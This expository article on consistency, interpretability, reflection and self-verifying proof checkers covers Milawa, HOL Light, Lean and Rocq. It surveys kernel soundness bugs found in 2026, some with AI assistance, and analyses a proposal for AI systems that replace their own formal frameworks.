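3. *PA proves the consistency of a "cautious" list of the axioms.* PA cannot combine the results of step 2 into a proof of Con(PA⁻). Feferman's trick is to define a list that includes an axiom of PA⁻ only if the axioms up to that point are consistent. A contradiction derived from the list would use only finitely many axioms, and the last of these would not be on the list unless they were consistent. By step 2, every axiom of PA⁻ is in fact on the list, but PA does not prove this general statement.
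4. *PA defines a structure in which the listed axioms hold.* Whenever PA proves a theory consistent, it can define such a structure, by a formal version of the completeness theorem of logic. For each particular axiom of PA⁻, PA proves that the axiom is on the list and hence that its translation holds.

The cautious list also leads to an altered definition of provability. *Feferman Interpretability* (2024) notes that PA proves that 0 = 1 is not provable under this definition.

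### What the translation keeps

An interpretation also gives a way to build a structure for U inside any structure for T. Because PA has induction for all formulas, it can define a map that sends 0 to the new zero and each successor to the corresponding new successor. Joosten shows that this map places a copy of the old numbers at the beginning of the new ones.

Applying Feferman's interpretation to the ordinary numbers gives a structure that begins with a copy of 0, 1, 2, ... and continues with extra elements, each larger than every ordinary number. One of the extra elements satisfies the formula for "x codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA", though no ordinary number does. The translated axiom ¬Con(PA) is true because "some number" now includes the extra elements.

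The translation thus preserves the form of every proof and the result of every calculation with ordinary numbers. Π1 theorems are also true of the ordinary numbers, because if every element of the longer structure has a property P that can be checked by calculation, then so does every ordinary number. Σ1 theorems may be false of the ordinary numbers, because the only elements with property P may be extra ones.

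One extension of PA interprets another exactly when it proves all the other's Π1 theorems, a result that *Extensional Independence* (2025) uses. PA therefore does not interpret PA⁺, because Con(PA) is a Π1 theorem of PA⁺ that PA does not prove. So requiring the old system to interpret the new one still allows PA⁻ and excludes PA⁺.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Independence and Large Cardinals* distinguishes three ways a sentence φ can be independent of a theory T, meaning that T neither proves nor refutes φ.

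| T interprets | Example |
|---|---|
| Exactly one of T + φ and T + ¬φ | φ is Con(T), and T interprets only T + ¬Con(T) |
| Both | The continuum hypothesis, with T = ZFC; also some specially constructed arithmetical sentences |
| Neither | Specially constructed Π1 sentences; no natural example is known |

A new theory passes the test exactly when T interprets it. For any arithmetical sentence φ, either φ or ¬φ is false, so one of T + φ and T + ¬φ has a false axiom. If T interprets both, the theory with the false axiom passes. If T interprets neither, the theory with the true axiom fails. If T interprets exactly one, it may be the one with the false axiom. For example, T interprets T + ¬Con(T) but not T + Con(T), although Con(T) is true if T is consistent.

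### Why the continuum hypothesis is different

Set theorists routinely rely on relative consistency proofs, and the standard example is the continuum hypothesis. Gödel showed that if ZFC is consistent, it remains so when we add the hypothesis. He built a restricted universe of sets, called L, in stages, admitting at each stage only the subsets of the previous stage that a formula can define. The axioms of ZFC and the continuum hypothesis all hold in L. In 1963 Paul Cohen showed that ZFC also remains consistent if we add the negation of the hypothesis instead. He used a method called forcing, which extends a universe of sets rather than restricting it.

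Consistency is enough for these proofs because they are only about provability. ZFC does not refute the continuum hypothesis exactly when ZFC plus the hypothesis is consistent. The proofs do not show whether the hypothesis is true.

Adding the continuum hypothesis or its negation to ZFC does no harm in arithmetic. L has the same natural numbers as the full universe of sets, and forcing adds no new ones, so an arithmetical sentence keeps its truth value through both constructions. ZFC therefore proves the same arithmetical sentences with the hypothesis, with its negation, or with neither. If ZFC proves only true arithmetical sentences, so do both extensions. This guarantee comes from how Gödel and Cohen built their structures. Feferman's interpretation also gives relative consistency, but it adds new "numbers", so an arithmetical sentence can change its truth value.

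Other questions in set theory are more like Con(PA). One is whether all projective sets, a large class of sets of real numbers, have a well-defined size in the sense of measure theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses PM for the statement that they do. Gödel's L shows that ZFC + ¬PM is consistent if ZFC is. But Saharon Shelah proved in 1984 that ZFC + PM implies Con(ZFC), so ZFC, if consistent, cannot prove that ZFC + PM is consistent if ZFC is. Set theorists obtain the consistency of ZFC + PM by assuming the consistency of a stronger theory, ZFC plus an axiom that a certain very large infinite set exists. Here too, failing the test is not evidence that an axiom is false. Meadows describes determinacy axioms, which make larger families of sets measurable, as archetypal natural extensions of ZFC.

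In effect, set theorists exclude odd theories such as ZFC + ¬Con(ZFC) when they say that all "natural" extensions of ZFC fall into a single order of consistency strength. Meadows quotes John Steel's explanation that a natural theory is one that set theorists considered because they had a set-theoretic idea behind it. That describes the practice reasonably well, but a computer can't check whether a theory meets this condition, so a system couldn't use it to exclude odd theories. Meadows also doubts that there is a robust distinction between ordinary mathematical content and statements about proofs.

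Pakhomov and Walsh (2018), in *Reflection Ranks and Ordinal Analysis*, observe that when logicians show that U proves a familiar theory T consistent, they often also show that U proves a large class of T's theorems true. Pakhomov and Walsh therefore propose comparing theories by this stronger condition, which avoids some of the pathologies of comparing them by consistency alone. The resulting order is coarser, but it contains no infinite descending sequences among theories that are sound in the relevant sense.

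### A proposal based on consistency and translation

In *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension*, Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues (2026) describe a design for AI systems that repeatedly replace their own formal framework. They contrast it with the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful. They argue that such a program remains confined to what its original axioms imply. This fits the fact that a successor that T has proved truthful proves nothing new in T's language.

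In place of a proof, they impose conditions on the successor:

- **Regularity.** A computer can list the successor's axioms, the successor is consistent, and it interprets Q.
- **Reflective adequacy.** There is a translation from the old language into the new one under which the successor can represent the old system's sentences and proofs.
- **Decisiveness.** The successor proves or refutes the translation of at least one sentence that the old system could neither prove nor refute.

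If PA is sound, PA⁻ meets all three conditions as a successor to PA. It adds one axiom to PA, is consistent, and contains Q. The two theories share a language, so the translation can leave every sentence unchanged. PA⁻ also refutes Con(PA), so it settles a sentence that PA leaves undecided.

PA⁻ does more than reflective adequacy requires, because it keeps all of PA's theorems. Hegelich and colleagues state that a successor need not include its predecessor and that the translation need not preserve the interpretation of what it translates. Reflective adequacy seems to add little to regularity, since any theory that interprets Q can already represent every relation a computer can check, including "y codes a proof of x in PA".

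They also assume what they call "inferential soundness", which requires only that the system take no position on a sentence unless its current framework proves or refutes that sentence. The positions don't have to be true, so a system whose framework is PA⁻ can take the position that PA is inconsistent and still satisfy the assumption.

PA⁺ also meets the three conditions, so they do not distinguish the true successor from the false one. One of the paper's theorems implies that they regularly fail to do so. It concerns a proof search that has stalled on a sentence x after reducing it to some simpler sentences. If x is undecidable, at least one of the simpler sentences, b, is undecidable too, because deciding all of them would settle x. Under the theorem's assumptions, the system may then add either b or ¬b.

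Suppose, for example, x is the conjunction of Con(PA) and some theorem of PA that the search has not yet proved. The search splits x into its two parts, and the construction allows both PA⁺ and PA⁻ as successors. With k independent undecidable sentences, there are 2ᵏ successors, one for each combination of truth values. If the sentences are arithmetical, only one combination is correct for all of them.

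The paper does not promise that successors will be true, or even that they will work. It states that "recursive extension does not imply success", since a successor may leave the original problem unsolved or introduce inconsistencies of its own. A second theorem explains part of the difficulty by showing that the system cannot generally determine whether b is undecidable or just not yet decided. If PA proves b, then adding ¬b makes the theory inconsistent, while adding b contributes nothing new. An acceptable successor must be consistent by definition, but the old system has no general way to check that it is.

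Hegelich and colleagues rely on further inference, relative consistency checks, and empirical or goal-based evaluation to weed out bad candidates. Further inference can expose an inconsistent successor, but PA⁻ is consistent. A relative consistency check carried out in PA would keep PA⁻ and discard PA⁺. Testing individual numbers would not refute the axiom ¬Con(PA) either, because the axiom states only that some number encodes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA.

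For Π1 sentences, the simplest kind, a system can follow a better rule, which is to always add the sentence and never its negation. If PA leaves a Π1 sentence undecided, the sentence is true, because PA would refute it if there were a counterexample. A system following this rule would therefore choose PA⁺ over PA⁻. It might still add a false Π1 sentence whose counterexample it had not yet found, but the resulting theory would be inconsistent, and a long enough search would reveal the mistake. There is no such rule for sentences with more alternations of "for all" and "there is", because being undecided in PA does not show whether they are true.

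## Which upgrades can the old system verify completely?

A successor that T certifies proves nothing new in T's language, but its proofs of the old theorems may be much shorter. For many upgrades of this kind, T can prove the following statement:

For every sentence φ of T's language, if U proves φ, then T proves φ.

Löb's theorem doesn't prevent T from proving the statement, because the statement's conclusion is "T proves φ" rather than φ itself. If the statement is true and U proves every theorem of T, then U and T prove the same sentences of T's language, so U is exactly as truthful as T.

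T's consistency is not enough to make this verification reliable. The theory PA⁻, which has the false axiom ¬Con(PA), is consistent but proves its own inconsistency, and hence that it proves every sentence. It therefore proves the statement above for any successor, even one with the axiom 0 = 1. If T is Σ1-sound, however, the statement is true whenever T proves it, because the statement is Π2.

### Derived and admissible rules

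The easiest upgrades to verify add derived rules, whose conclusions follow from their premises by a fixed series of the old system's own steps. *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (Davis and Myreen, 2015) gives the example of inferring B ∨ A from A ∨ B. Its logic has an axiom scheme ¬A ∨ A and a "cut" rule, which infers B ∨ C from A ∨ B and ¬A ∨ C. If C is A, applying cut to A ∨ B and ¬A ∨ A gives B ∨ A. Anyone can remove the new rule from a proof by replacing each use of it with these steps.

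A rule is admissible if T proves the conclusion whenever it proves the premises, even if the conclusion can't be derived from the premises in T. For example, the rule "from φ, infer Prov_PA(⌜φ⌝)" is admissible for PA. The rule adds no theorems to PA, by the first provability condition, and PA can prove that it adds none.

Admissible rules are only safe for premises that T itself proves, so adding an axiom to T can make them unsafe. For example, the rule that infers "PA proves φ" from φ is harmless in PA. But suppose we keep it and add the true axiom Con(PA). The rule then yields "PA proves Con(PA)", which by Gödel's second theorem implies that PA is inconsistent, contradicting the axiom. Derived rules remain valid whatever axioms we add, but we have to recheck an admissible rule after each addition.

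The converse rule, "from Prov_PA(⌜φ⌝), infer φ", also adds no theorems if PA is sound, but PA cannot verify this. For φ = (0 = 1), PA would have to prove that if it proves its own inconsistency, then it is inconsistent. By Löb's theorem, PA would then prove its own inconsistency, which is impossible if PA is sound. So T cannot verify every upgrade that adds no theorems.

### New symbols

Mathematicians often extend their language by definitions. PA has no symbol for "less than", but we can add one with the axiom x < y ↔ ∃z (x + Sz = y). Replacing the symbol by its definition turns every proof in the new theory into a proof in PA, so the extension is conservative.

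Function definitions need to be checked before they are added. If T proves that for each x exactly one y satisfies a formula, it is safe to add a symbol for the function that takes x to y. Without that proof, the definition can be inconsistent. Davis and Myreen mention the equation f(x) = 1 + f(x), which would make a number one more than itself. Their system, Milawa, therefore accepts a recursive definition only with a proof that the recursion ends. The user names a quantity, such as the length of a list, and proves that it decreases at every recursive call.

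Designers can get the conditions wrong. Harrison recalls in *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* that early versions of HOL, a family of proof assistants for higher-order logic, let users define a constant by a formula with a type variable that did not occur in the constant's own type. Such a definition can lead to a contradiction. Suppose the constant c is defined as "any two objects of type α are equal". Then c is true if α is a type with one object, but false if α is the type of truth values. Since α does not occur in c's own type, c is the same constant in both cases, so it is both true and false.

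### How much shorter proofs can become

Even plain abbreviations can make formulas much shorter. Let D₁(x) be SSx, and let each later function apply the previous one twice, so that D₂(x) is D₁(D₁(x)). Thirty of these short definitions let us write D₃₀(0) = D₃₀(0) on a single line, but writing either side in PA's original language takes about a billion copies of S.

An example that goes back to Rohit Parikh's 1971 work uses a self-referential sentence to get a far larger reduction in proof length. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence G that is equivalent in PA to "no PA proof of G has fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols".

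1. *PA has no short proof of G.* If it had one, G would be false, and PA could refute G by checking that proof. PA would then be inconsistent.
2. *PA does prove G.* Only finitely many strings have fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols, and PA can check one by one that none of them is a proof of G. By step 1, this or any other proof of G has at least 10¹⁰⁰ symbols, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.
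3. *PA has a short proof that it proves G.* Either some proof of G has fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols, in which case PA proves G, or none has, in which case checking all the strings amounts to a proof of G. The argument refers to the search without carrying it out.

If the successor is PA + G, then by step 3 PA has a short proof that G is already one of its theorems, and hence that PA + G proves nothing new. The upgrade replaces an impossibly long proof of G with a single line, and PA verifies the upgrade completely. PA can't use step 3 to shorten its own proof of G, because it has no general way to infer G from "PA proves G".

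Gödel's speed-up theorem, announced in 1936, compares arithmetic of some order, such as a theory of numbers and sets of numbers, with the stronger arithmetic of the next order. For every computable function f, some sentences provable in both theories have a proof of some length k in the stronger theory but only proofs longer than f(k) in the weaker one. If U is a conservative upgrade of T, some computable function of a proof's length in U bounds the length of the shortest proof in T, although that function may grow extremely fast. A computer can calculate such a bound by taking all the proofs in U up to length k and searching for a proof in T of each sentence of T's language that they prove. Every search succeeds because the upgrade is conservative.

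### PA and its finite parts

In one case, when U is a finite set F of PA's own axioms, PA can provide the stronger certificate, Prov_U(⌜φ⌝) → φ for every sentence φ. For each φ, the proof in PA goes as follows.

1. Choose a limit n on the number of quantifier switches that is large enough for φ and all the axioms in F. For the formula True_n that defines truth within this limit, PA proves True_n(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ.
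2. A proof of φ from F may make a detour through formulas far above the limit. Gerhard Gentzen showed in the 1930s how to remove such detours, so that only formulas built from parts of the axioms and of φ remain. PA can prove that his method works.
3. The axioms in F are true in the sense of True_n, because PA proves each of them, and every inference leads from truths to truths. By induction on the length of the proof, its last line φ is also true in this sense. By step 1, φ follows.

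The argument fails for PA as a whole because n depends on F. PA's induction axioms have no upper limit on their complexity, and no single truth formula covers formulas of every complexity. PA therefore proves that each F is consistent, but it doesn't prove the single statement that every F is consistent, which would amount to Con(PA).

PA proves the general statement that, for each finite part F of PA, PA proves F consistent. It can't conclude from this that every F is consistent, because it lacks the step from "provable" to "true". PA can still fully certify a successor restricted to a fixed finite part of PA, but that successor is weaker than PA, because if some finite part had all of PA's theorems, PA would prove its own consistency.

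### A proof checker that verifies its own extensions

Verified shortcuts matter most to people who write fully formal proofs, because those proofs are long. In 1979 Martin Davis and Jacob Schwartz proposed proof checkers that would accept a new rule of inference after checking a proof that the rule adds no new theorems. Two years later Robert Boyer and J Moore built a related idea into their theorem prover. A user could write a program that simplifies expressions, for example by cancelling equal terms on both sides of an equation, and prove that it never changes an expression's value. The prover would then run the program in place of the individual proof steps.

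Jared Davis's Milawa takes the idea much further. Its kernel, the part of the program that decides what counts as proved, is 1,700 lines of Lisp. The first 800 lines are the original proof checker, which accepts only proofs written out in full. A command called "switch" replaces this checker with one the user has written. The user must first prove what Davis and Myreen call the fidelity claim, which says that whenever the new checker accepts x as a proof, there is a full proof of the same conclusion that the original checker would accept. This is the statement at the start of this section, with the two checkers in place of U and T.

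Milawa goes through ten such replacements, from Level 2 to Level 11. Level 2 adds 26 simple rules, including the one that turns A ∨ B into B ∨ A. Later levels add rules for equality, splitting into cases, and rewriting expressions. The last level accepts whole sequences of proof-search commands as a single step. Each fidelity claim is that a full Level 1 proof exists, however many levels lie in between, so errors don't accumulate if Level 1 is sound. Davis calls Milawa self-verifying because the finished prover finds the proofs that justify the intermediate checkers.

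The early levels required large proofs, but higher levels made proofs much smaller and faster to check. The original checker had to accept a 1.7-gigabyte proof, with 4,188 theorems, of the fidelity claim for Level 2. As a test, Davis and Myreen had the system construct one moderately difficult proof at every level. At Level 1, the attempt failed after allocating more than 25 gigabytes of memory. Checking the proof took almost nine hours at Level 2 and under three minutes at Level 11, where the proof was about 300 times smaller.

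The fidelity claim is about a function in Milawa's logic, but after the switch Milawa runs a Lisp program with the same name, so the proof is useful only if the two always behave the same. The kernel generates each program from its logical definition, which works because the logic was designed to resemble Lisp. Davis and Myreen then used another proof assistant, HOL4, to prove that Milawa's logic is sound, that the kernel follows the logic, and that Jitawa, a Lisp system written for the purpose, executes the kernel correctly. Their final theorem, which covers 8,200 lines of machine code, is that Milawa never accepts a false statement, whatever switches the user makes.

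### Checking a checker in its own logic

Milawa could prove that its extensions were faithful to its kernel, but the proof that the kernel is sound came from HOL4, whose logic is stronger. In a 2006 paper, Harrison tried to verify HOL Light using HOL Light itself. HOL Light is a relative of HOL4 with a kernel of about 400 lines. Because of Gödel's theorem, he could not expect to prove the consistency of its full logic, so he proved two related results instead.

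HOL Light can prove the consistency of a weaker version of its logic that lacks the axiom of infinity, which states that there are infinitely many individuals. Without this axiom, we can interpret the type of individuals as a set with one element. Every type built from it is then finite, and all the types together fit into one infinite set, which the full logic can prove exists.

The second result keeps the axiom of infinity. The types include the natural numbers, sets of natural numbers, sets of such sets, and so on, and HOL Light cannot prove that any one set is large enough to hold them all. Harrison added an axiom that such a set exists. With this axiom, which is provable in standard set theory, HOL Light proves the consistency of its original logic. The proofs of the two results are nearly identical because both depend only on having a large enough set.

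Neither result is about the system actually in use, but a proof about the weaker logic still checks the code Harrison was worried about, which handles the renaming of variables. He says that almost all implementation bugs in HOL systems have involved this renaming, and that such a bug produces a contradiction with or without the axiom of infinity. For instance, HOL Light allows two variables with the same name and different types. A function that takes a truth value x and returns a different variable, also named x but of type α, is constant. If a program carelessly replaces α with the type of truth values, the two variables merge and the function returns its input instead. The proof checks the code that prevents this.

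HOL Light could also have accepted a false correctness proof because of a bug. Harrison considers it unlikely that a bug nobody had noticed elsewhere would show up in just this proof, and Isabelle, another proof assistant, can recheck the proof with different code.

Harrison's model left out the rules for making definitions. *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic* (Kumar, Arthan and colleagues) added them and proved that a version of the kernel in CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler, follows the rules of the logic. This approach also needs a large enough universe of sets, and Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) had to assume a "large enough" type to get a reflection principle for the same logic. Candle (Oskar Abrahamsson and colleagues, 2022) extends the guarantee to a complete, usable clone of HOL Light and its machine code.

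Rocq (formerly Coq) and Lean use type theories, in which checking a proof amounts to checking that an expression has the right type. This often requires computing what expressions reduce to. If every such computation ends, one can usually show that the theory is consistent, because a finished proof of a contradiction would have to take a form that the rules do not allow. Rocq therefore cannot be expected to prove that its own computations always end, by Gödel's theorem. MetaRocq, a project to verify a type checker for Rocq inside Rocq, assumes as an axiom that these computations end.

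In Lean the corresponding axiom would be false, since some expressions compute forever. Carneiro's checker, *Lean4Lean* (2024), avoids the problem by limiting certain nested calls to 1,000. If it reaches the limit, it reports an error and accepts nothing. Carneiro can then prove that any answer it gives is right without proving that it always gives one. The limit is high enough to check Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. This takes the checker 59 minutes, compared with 45 for Lean's own kernel.

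| Checker | Proof carried out in | Result | Assumed or left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milawa, Levels 2 to 11 | Milawa | Each level accepts only Level 1 theorems | The Lisp programs match their logical definitions |
| Milawa's kernel | HOL4 | Every accepted theorem is true, down to machine code | A model of the processor; 200 lines of C |
| HOL Light without infinity | HOL Light | The logic is consistent | Definitions |
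| HOL Light with infinity | HOL Light plus an axiom | The logic is consistent | A larger universe of sets; definitions |
| HOL Light kernel in CakeML | HOL4 | The logic, with definitions, is sound, and the program follows it | A large enough universe of sets |
| Candle | HOL4 | Every exported theorem is valid, down to machine code | A large enough universe of sets |
| MetaRocq | Rocq | The type checker is correct and complete | Computations end; a correct test for recursive definitions |
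| Lean4Lean | Lean | The main functions give only correct answers | Datatypes, additions to the library, and some conjectures about types |

Carneiro's 2019 master's thesis gives a separate proof that Lean's logic is consistent. The proof assumes standard set theory and, for each number n, the existence of n inaccessible cardinals, which are very large infinite sets. While formalising the thesis, Carneiro found an error in its proof that an expression has essentially only one type. A lemma needed a measure of complexity to stay at the larger of two values when one expression is substituted into another, but the values can add up. The consistency proof still holds by another route. The claim about types is again a conjecture, and Lean4Lean's correctness proof depends on some form of it.

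### Where kernels have failed

A failed attempt to prove a theorem led Carneiro to a bug in Lean's kernel. To save time, the kernel stores a 20-bit number for each expression that records how far its variables reach. In a deeply nested expression this number overflowed, and the error handler continued with the value 0. The kernel therefore treated the expression as containing no variables, which made it possible to derive a contradiction.

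People using AI systems found more bugs in the summer of 2026. In July, according to Lean (2026), Patrick Hulin used GPT-5.6 Sol to find one that a malicious program could exploit if it ran in the same process as the kernel. A few days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem in mathematics. The disproof exploited the way the kernel handled nested datatypes. According to Lean's release notes, when none of a datatype's components used a parameter, the kernel dropped that parameter without checking it, so an ill-typed expression there could go undetected. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes the Lean developers as calling this an implementation bug and "not a hole in Lean's meta-theory".

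Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then reported three more ways to prove a contradiction, found with the company's internal models. Lean's notes for August describe all three:

- The kernel stored pairs of expressions that it had found equal and combined them, so that if a equals b and b equals c, then a equals c. That is correct reasoning, but the kernel's direct test is incomplete and could fail to find a and c equal. The result of a comparison therefore depended on which comparisons had come before, and an attacker could use this to build a datatype with mismatched rules.
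- One test for whether an expression is a proposition returned "no" when it should have rejected the expression. This let a proof extract data from places where Lean's logic forbids it.
- A 32-bit counter of references to an object in memory could overflow, which let an attacker corrupt the kernel's data on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory.

These gaps are all in the code, but a different kind arises when a program and its logical description disagree, which Milawa's designers took great care to prevent. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a short, bogus proof that Lean marked as correct. The proof exploits a function that extracts pieces of text, and the company stresses that the kernel was not at fault. Lean's September notes list a fix for a mismatch between this function's logical model and its behavior when run.

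Rocq had a similar problem. It sorts types into levels so that no type can contain itself, and users can switch this check off within a module. OSV's *Rocq Prover through 9.2.0 Universe Checking State Desynchronised After Module Close* describes a bug in the code that left one copy of the setting off after the module ended, while Rocq reported the check as on. A known paradox then yields a contradiction.

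Two other Rocq bugs are harder to classify because either the code or the rule it implements could be at fault. Both concern the guard checker, which is supposed to accept only recursive definitions that terminate. NVD's *CVE-2026-72705 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, reports that the checker misses recursive calls that a function makes through its own arguments. VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover through guard checker trusts corrupted recursive tree after transport* reports a non-terminating definition that proves some number equal to its own successor. Harrison remarks that it is not always easy to tell faults in the code from faults in the rule without a rigorous specification of the logic.

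The bugs cluster in parts that the correctness proofs had not covered. MetaRocq assumes that the guard checker is correct. Lean4Lean's proofs do not yet cover datatypes, and its code for nested datatypes had the same bug as the official kernel because Carneiro had ported that code from the kernel.

A second, independently written checker helps, but a false proof can still get past both. Nanoda, a Lean checker written in Rust, did not have the nested-datatype bug, yet a week-old version of it also accepted Kumar's "disproof". That version had an unrelated bug, and the proof was built so that the expression the official kernel never inspected was one that the old nanoda accepted.

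## What happens if a system is strengthened again and again?

We can repeat the step from PA to PA + Con(PA) as often as we like. Let T₀ be PA, and let each later theory add the consistency of the one before it:

T₁ = T₀ + Con(T₀), T₂ = T₁ + Con(T₁), T₃ = T₂ + Con(T₂), ...

All these theories are sound if PA is, because each step then adds a true axiom. Each theory proves that all the earlier ones are consistent. But by Gödel's second theorem, none of them proves its own consistency, let alone its own soundness.

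Adding uniform reflection at each step strengthens the system more than adding a consistency statement. Let R₀ be PA, and let R_(n+1) be R_n plus uniform reflection for R_n. R₁ proves that every T_n is consistent, by induction on n. Suppose T_n is consistent but T_(n+1) is not. Since T_(n+1) is equivalent to PA + Con(T_n), PA proves ¬Con(T_n). By reflection for PA, ¬Con(T_n) is true, which contradicts the assumption that T_n is consistent.

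For weak theories, logicians know exactly how many additions of ordinary consistency match one addition of 1-consistency. Elementary arithmetic (EA) has exponentiation but allows induction only for formulas whose quantifiers are bounded, as in "for every x below y". Pona and Joosten explain that adding the 1-consistency of EA to EA yields the same Π1 theorems as adding ordinary consistency repeatedly, through all the finite stages.

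### Continuing past the finite stages

Let T_ω have the axioms of all the theories T₀, T₁, T₂, ... together. A proof of a contradiction in T_ω would use only finitely many axioms, so it would already be a proof in some T_n. T_ω is therefore consistent if every T_n is. T_ω doesn't prove its own consistency either, so we can strengthen it to T_(ω+1) = T_ω + Con(T_ω).

The subscripts are now ordinals, which extend counting beyond the finite numbers. The ordinal ω comes after 0, 1, 2, ..., followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, then ω·2, and much later ω² and ω^ω. Each ordinal is the length of a well-ordering, a linear ordering with no infinite descending sequence. Many infinite ordinals have a finite description that a computer can use. For example, putting all the even numbers before all the odd ones gives an ordering of length ω·2. A program that decides which of two numbers comes first in this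 ordering can serve as a name for ω·2.

We need such names because writing Con(T_ω) as an arithmetical sentence requires a formula that defines the axioms of T_ω. In general, Walsh (2021), in *On the hierarchy of natural theories*, defines the axioms of T_α as those of PA together with Con(T_β) for each β before α. This definition refers to itself, but the diagonal lemma supplies a formula that satisfies it. However, an infinite ordinal has many names, and two names for the same ordinal can lead to theories with different theorems.

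### Turing's theorem

In 1939 Alan Turing proved that repeatedly adding consistency statements is enough to prove every true Π1 sentence. For each such sentence φ, there is a name for ω + 1 under which T_(ω+1) proves φ. This does not get around Gödel's first theorem, because the proof builds φ into the name.

In Stephen Kleene's system of names for ordinals, a name for ω is a program that lists names of smaller ordinals that increase towards ω. The obvious program lists 0, 1, 2, ... Suppose φ states that every number has property P. Let e be a program that also lists 0, 1, 2, ..., but tests each number for P. If it finds a counterexample, it next lists e + 1, the name for the successor of the ordinal e is supposed to name. A program can refer to its own code, much as a sentence can refer to itself. Let T_e be the theory that combines the theories at all the names e lists.

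1. Reason in PA, and suppose φ is false. Then e lists e + 1, so T_e includes T_(e+1), which has Con(T_e) as an axiom.
2. T_e therefore proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, which PA can itself prove, T_e is inconsistent.
3. So PA proves Con(T_e) → φ.
4. T_(e+1) has the axiom Con(T_e), so it proves φ.

If φ is true, e never finds a counterexample, so it lists exactly 0, 1, 2, ..., which means that e names ω and e + 1 names ω + 1. Walsh points out that the proof of φ does not use the infinitely many consistency statements added at the finite stages.

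If φ is false, e names no ordinal and T_(e+1) is inconsistent. So to know that T_(e+1) is a legitimate stage, we must already know that φ is true. Turing saw this and called the theorem "of no value". One could use it to "prove" Fermat's last theorem, but only by assuming Fermat's theorem when choosing the name. No single name works for every true Π1 sentence, because a consistent theory with computable axioms cannot prove them all.

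Turing also considered measuring the depth of a theorem by how many times a system must be strengthened to prove it. This measure fails if every name is allowed, but it gives sensible answers once we fix one natural system of names. Walsh describes how Lev Beklemishev used this approach, starting from a theory slightly stronger than EA. Iterating consistency ε₀ times gives the same Π1 theorems as PA, where ε₀ is the limit of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. PA + Con(PA) corresponds to ε₀·2. Logicians can recognise the natural names, but nobody has a precise definition that would let a computer exclude the others.

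### Feferman's theorem

Turing conjectured that iterating local reflection could prove every true arithmetical sentence, not just the Π1 ones. Solomon Feferman refuted this in 1962, but showed that it holds for uniform reflection. For every true arithmetical sentence φ, iterating uniform reflection from PA along some computable well-ordering yields a theory that proves φ.

Feferman's original proof used the ω-rule, which infers "every number has property P" from infinitely many premises, one for each number. He simulated the computable uses of this rule by iterating uniform reflection along a carefully chosen name, as *Reducing ω-model reflection to iterated syntactic reflection* (2021) explains. His proof is technically difficult and not widely known. *Feferman's completeness theorem* (Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger, 2024) gives a much shorter proof in three steps.

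1. *Turn φ into an ordering.* If φ is false, some function from numbers to numbers shows this, by supplying the examples that ¬φ says exist. Take all the finite beginnings of such functions in which no mistake has appeared yet. They form a tree, and an infinite branch through it amounts to a refutation of φ. Now arrange the nodes in a line, with every node placed after its own extensions. This gives a computable ordering L, which is a well-ordering exactly when φ is true.
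2. *Replace "well-ordered" with induction.* PA cannot express that L is well-ordered, because this is a claim about all sets of numbers. But it can express induction along L: if a property holds of an element whenever it holds of all earlier ones, it holds of every element. ACA₀, a theory of numbers and sets with the same arithmetical theorems as PA, proves that φ is true exactly when L is well-ordered. Pakhomov and colleagues deduce that PA proves φ if we add induction along L for all arithmetical formulas.
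3. *Derive the induction from reflection.* Add one more element at the end of L and iterate reflection along the result. Suppose stage b proves induction up to c, for each c before b. A later stage has uniform reflection for stage b, so it can conclude that induction up to c holds for every c before b. This gives induction up to b. By Löb's theorem, we may assume that PA proves the whole claim while we are proving it in PA, so the argument never requires a proof that L is well-ordered.

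Step 3 depends on uniform reflection because c is a variable. Local reflection would only yield separate conclusions for particular values of c.

The number of steps needed depends on the complexity of φ. For a true Π_(2n+1) sentence, an ordering of length ω^n + 1 is enough. For example, the twin prime conjecture (beyond every number there is a pair of primes that differ by 2) is a Π2 sentence, so if it is true, some ordering of length ω + 1 yields a proof of it. A true Π1 sentence needs only two steps. Pakhomov and colleagues also show that for each n ≥ 1, some true Π_(2n) sentence cannot be proved with any ordering of length ω^n or less.

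Kleene's system gives each finite number only one name, so the choice of name cannot encode a sentence before ω. With Kleene's names, ω^(n+1) + 1 steps are enough to prove any true Π_(2n+1) sentence, and every true arithmetical sentence is provable at some stage before ω^ω. Feferman's upper bound was larger than ω^(ω^ω).

With bounds this small, the information must come from the choice of L rather than the number of steps, which makes the theorem less impressive as a source of knowledge. In the sharper version of the proof, L has length ω^n if φ is true, and otherwise contains a copy of the rational numbers, which have infinite descending sequences. Anyone who can tell which kind of ordering L is can therefore already tell whether φ is true.

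Feferman showed that along some paths through Kleene's names, iterated uniform reflection proves every arithmetical truth. Following just one of these paths would avoid choosing a new ordering for each sentence, but Walsh notes that identifying such a path is harder than identifying the set of arithmetical truths itself.

### Using only orderings already proved well-ordered

An obvious remedy is to allow iteration along an ordering only after an earlier stage has proved that it is a well-ordering. Logicians call a sequence built this way an autonomous progression. If the theories include ACA₀, this rule blocks the trick in Feferman's theorem. ACA₀ proves that φ is equivalent to the statement that L is well-ordered, so any stage that proves L is well-ordered already proves φ.

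Pakhomov and Walsh studied one such progression, which starts with ACA₀ and adds reflection for Π¹₁ sentences in each round. These sentences can express that an ordering is a well-ordering. After α rounds, the theory proves well-orderedness for orderings of every length below ε_α, and for none of length ε_α or more. The ordinals ε₀, ε₁, ε₂, ... are the ordinal solutions of ω^x = x, in increasing order.

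Without any reflection, ACA₀ can prove well-orderedness for lengths below ε₀. The rule therefore permits any number of rounds below ε₀, and these rounds prove well-orderedness for all lengths below ε_(ε₀). That permits more rounds, which extend the proofs to all lengths below ε_(ε_(ε₀)), and so on. The process stops at the first ordinal α for which ε_α = α. Any number of rounds below α is permitted, but none of them proves that an ordering of length α is well-ordered.

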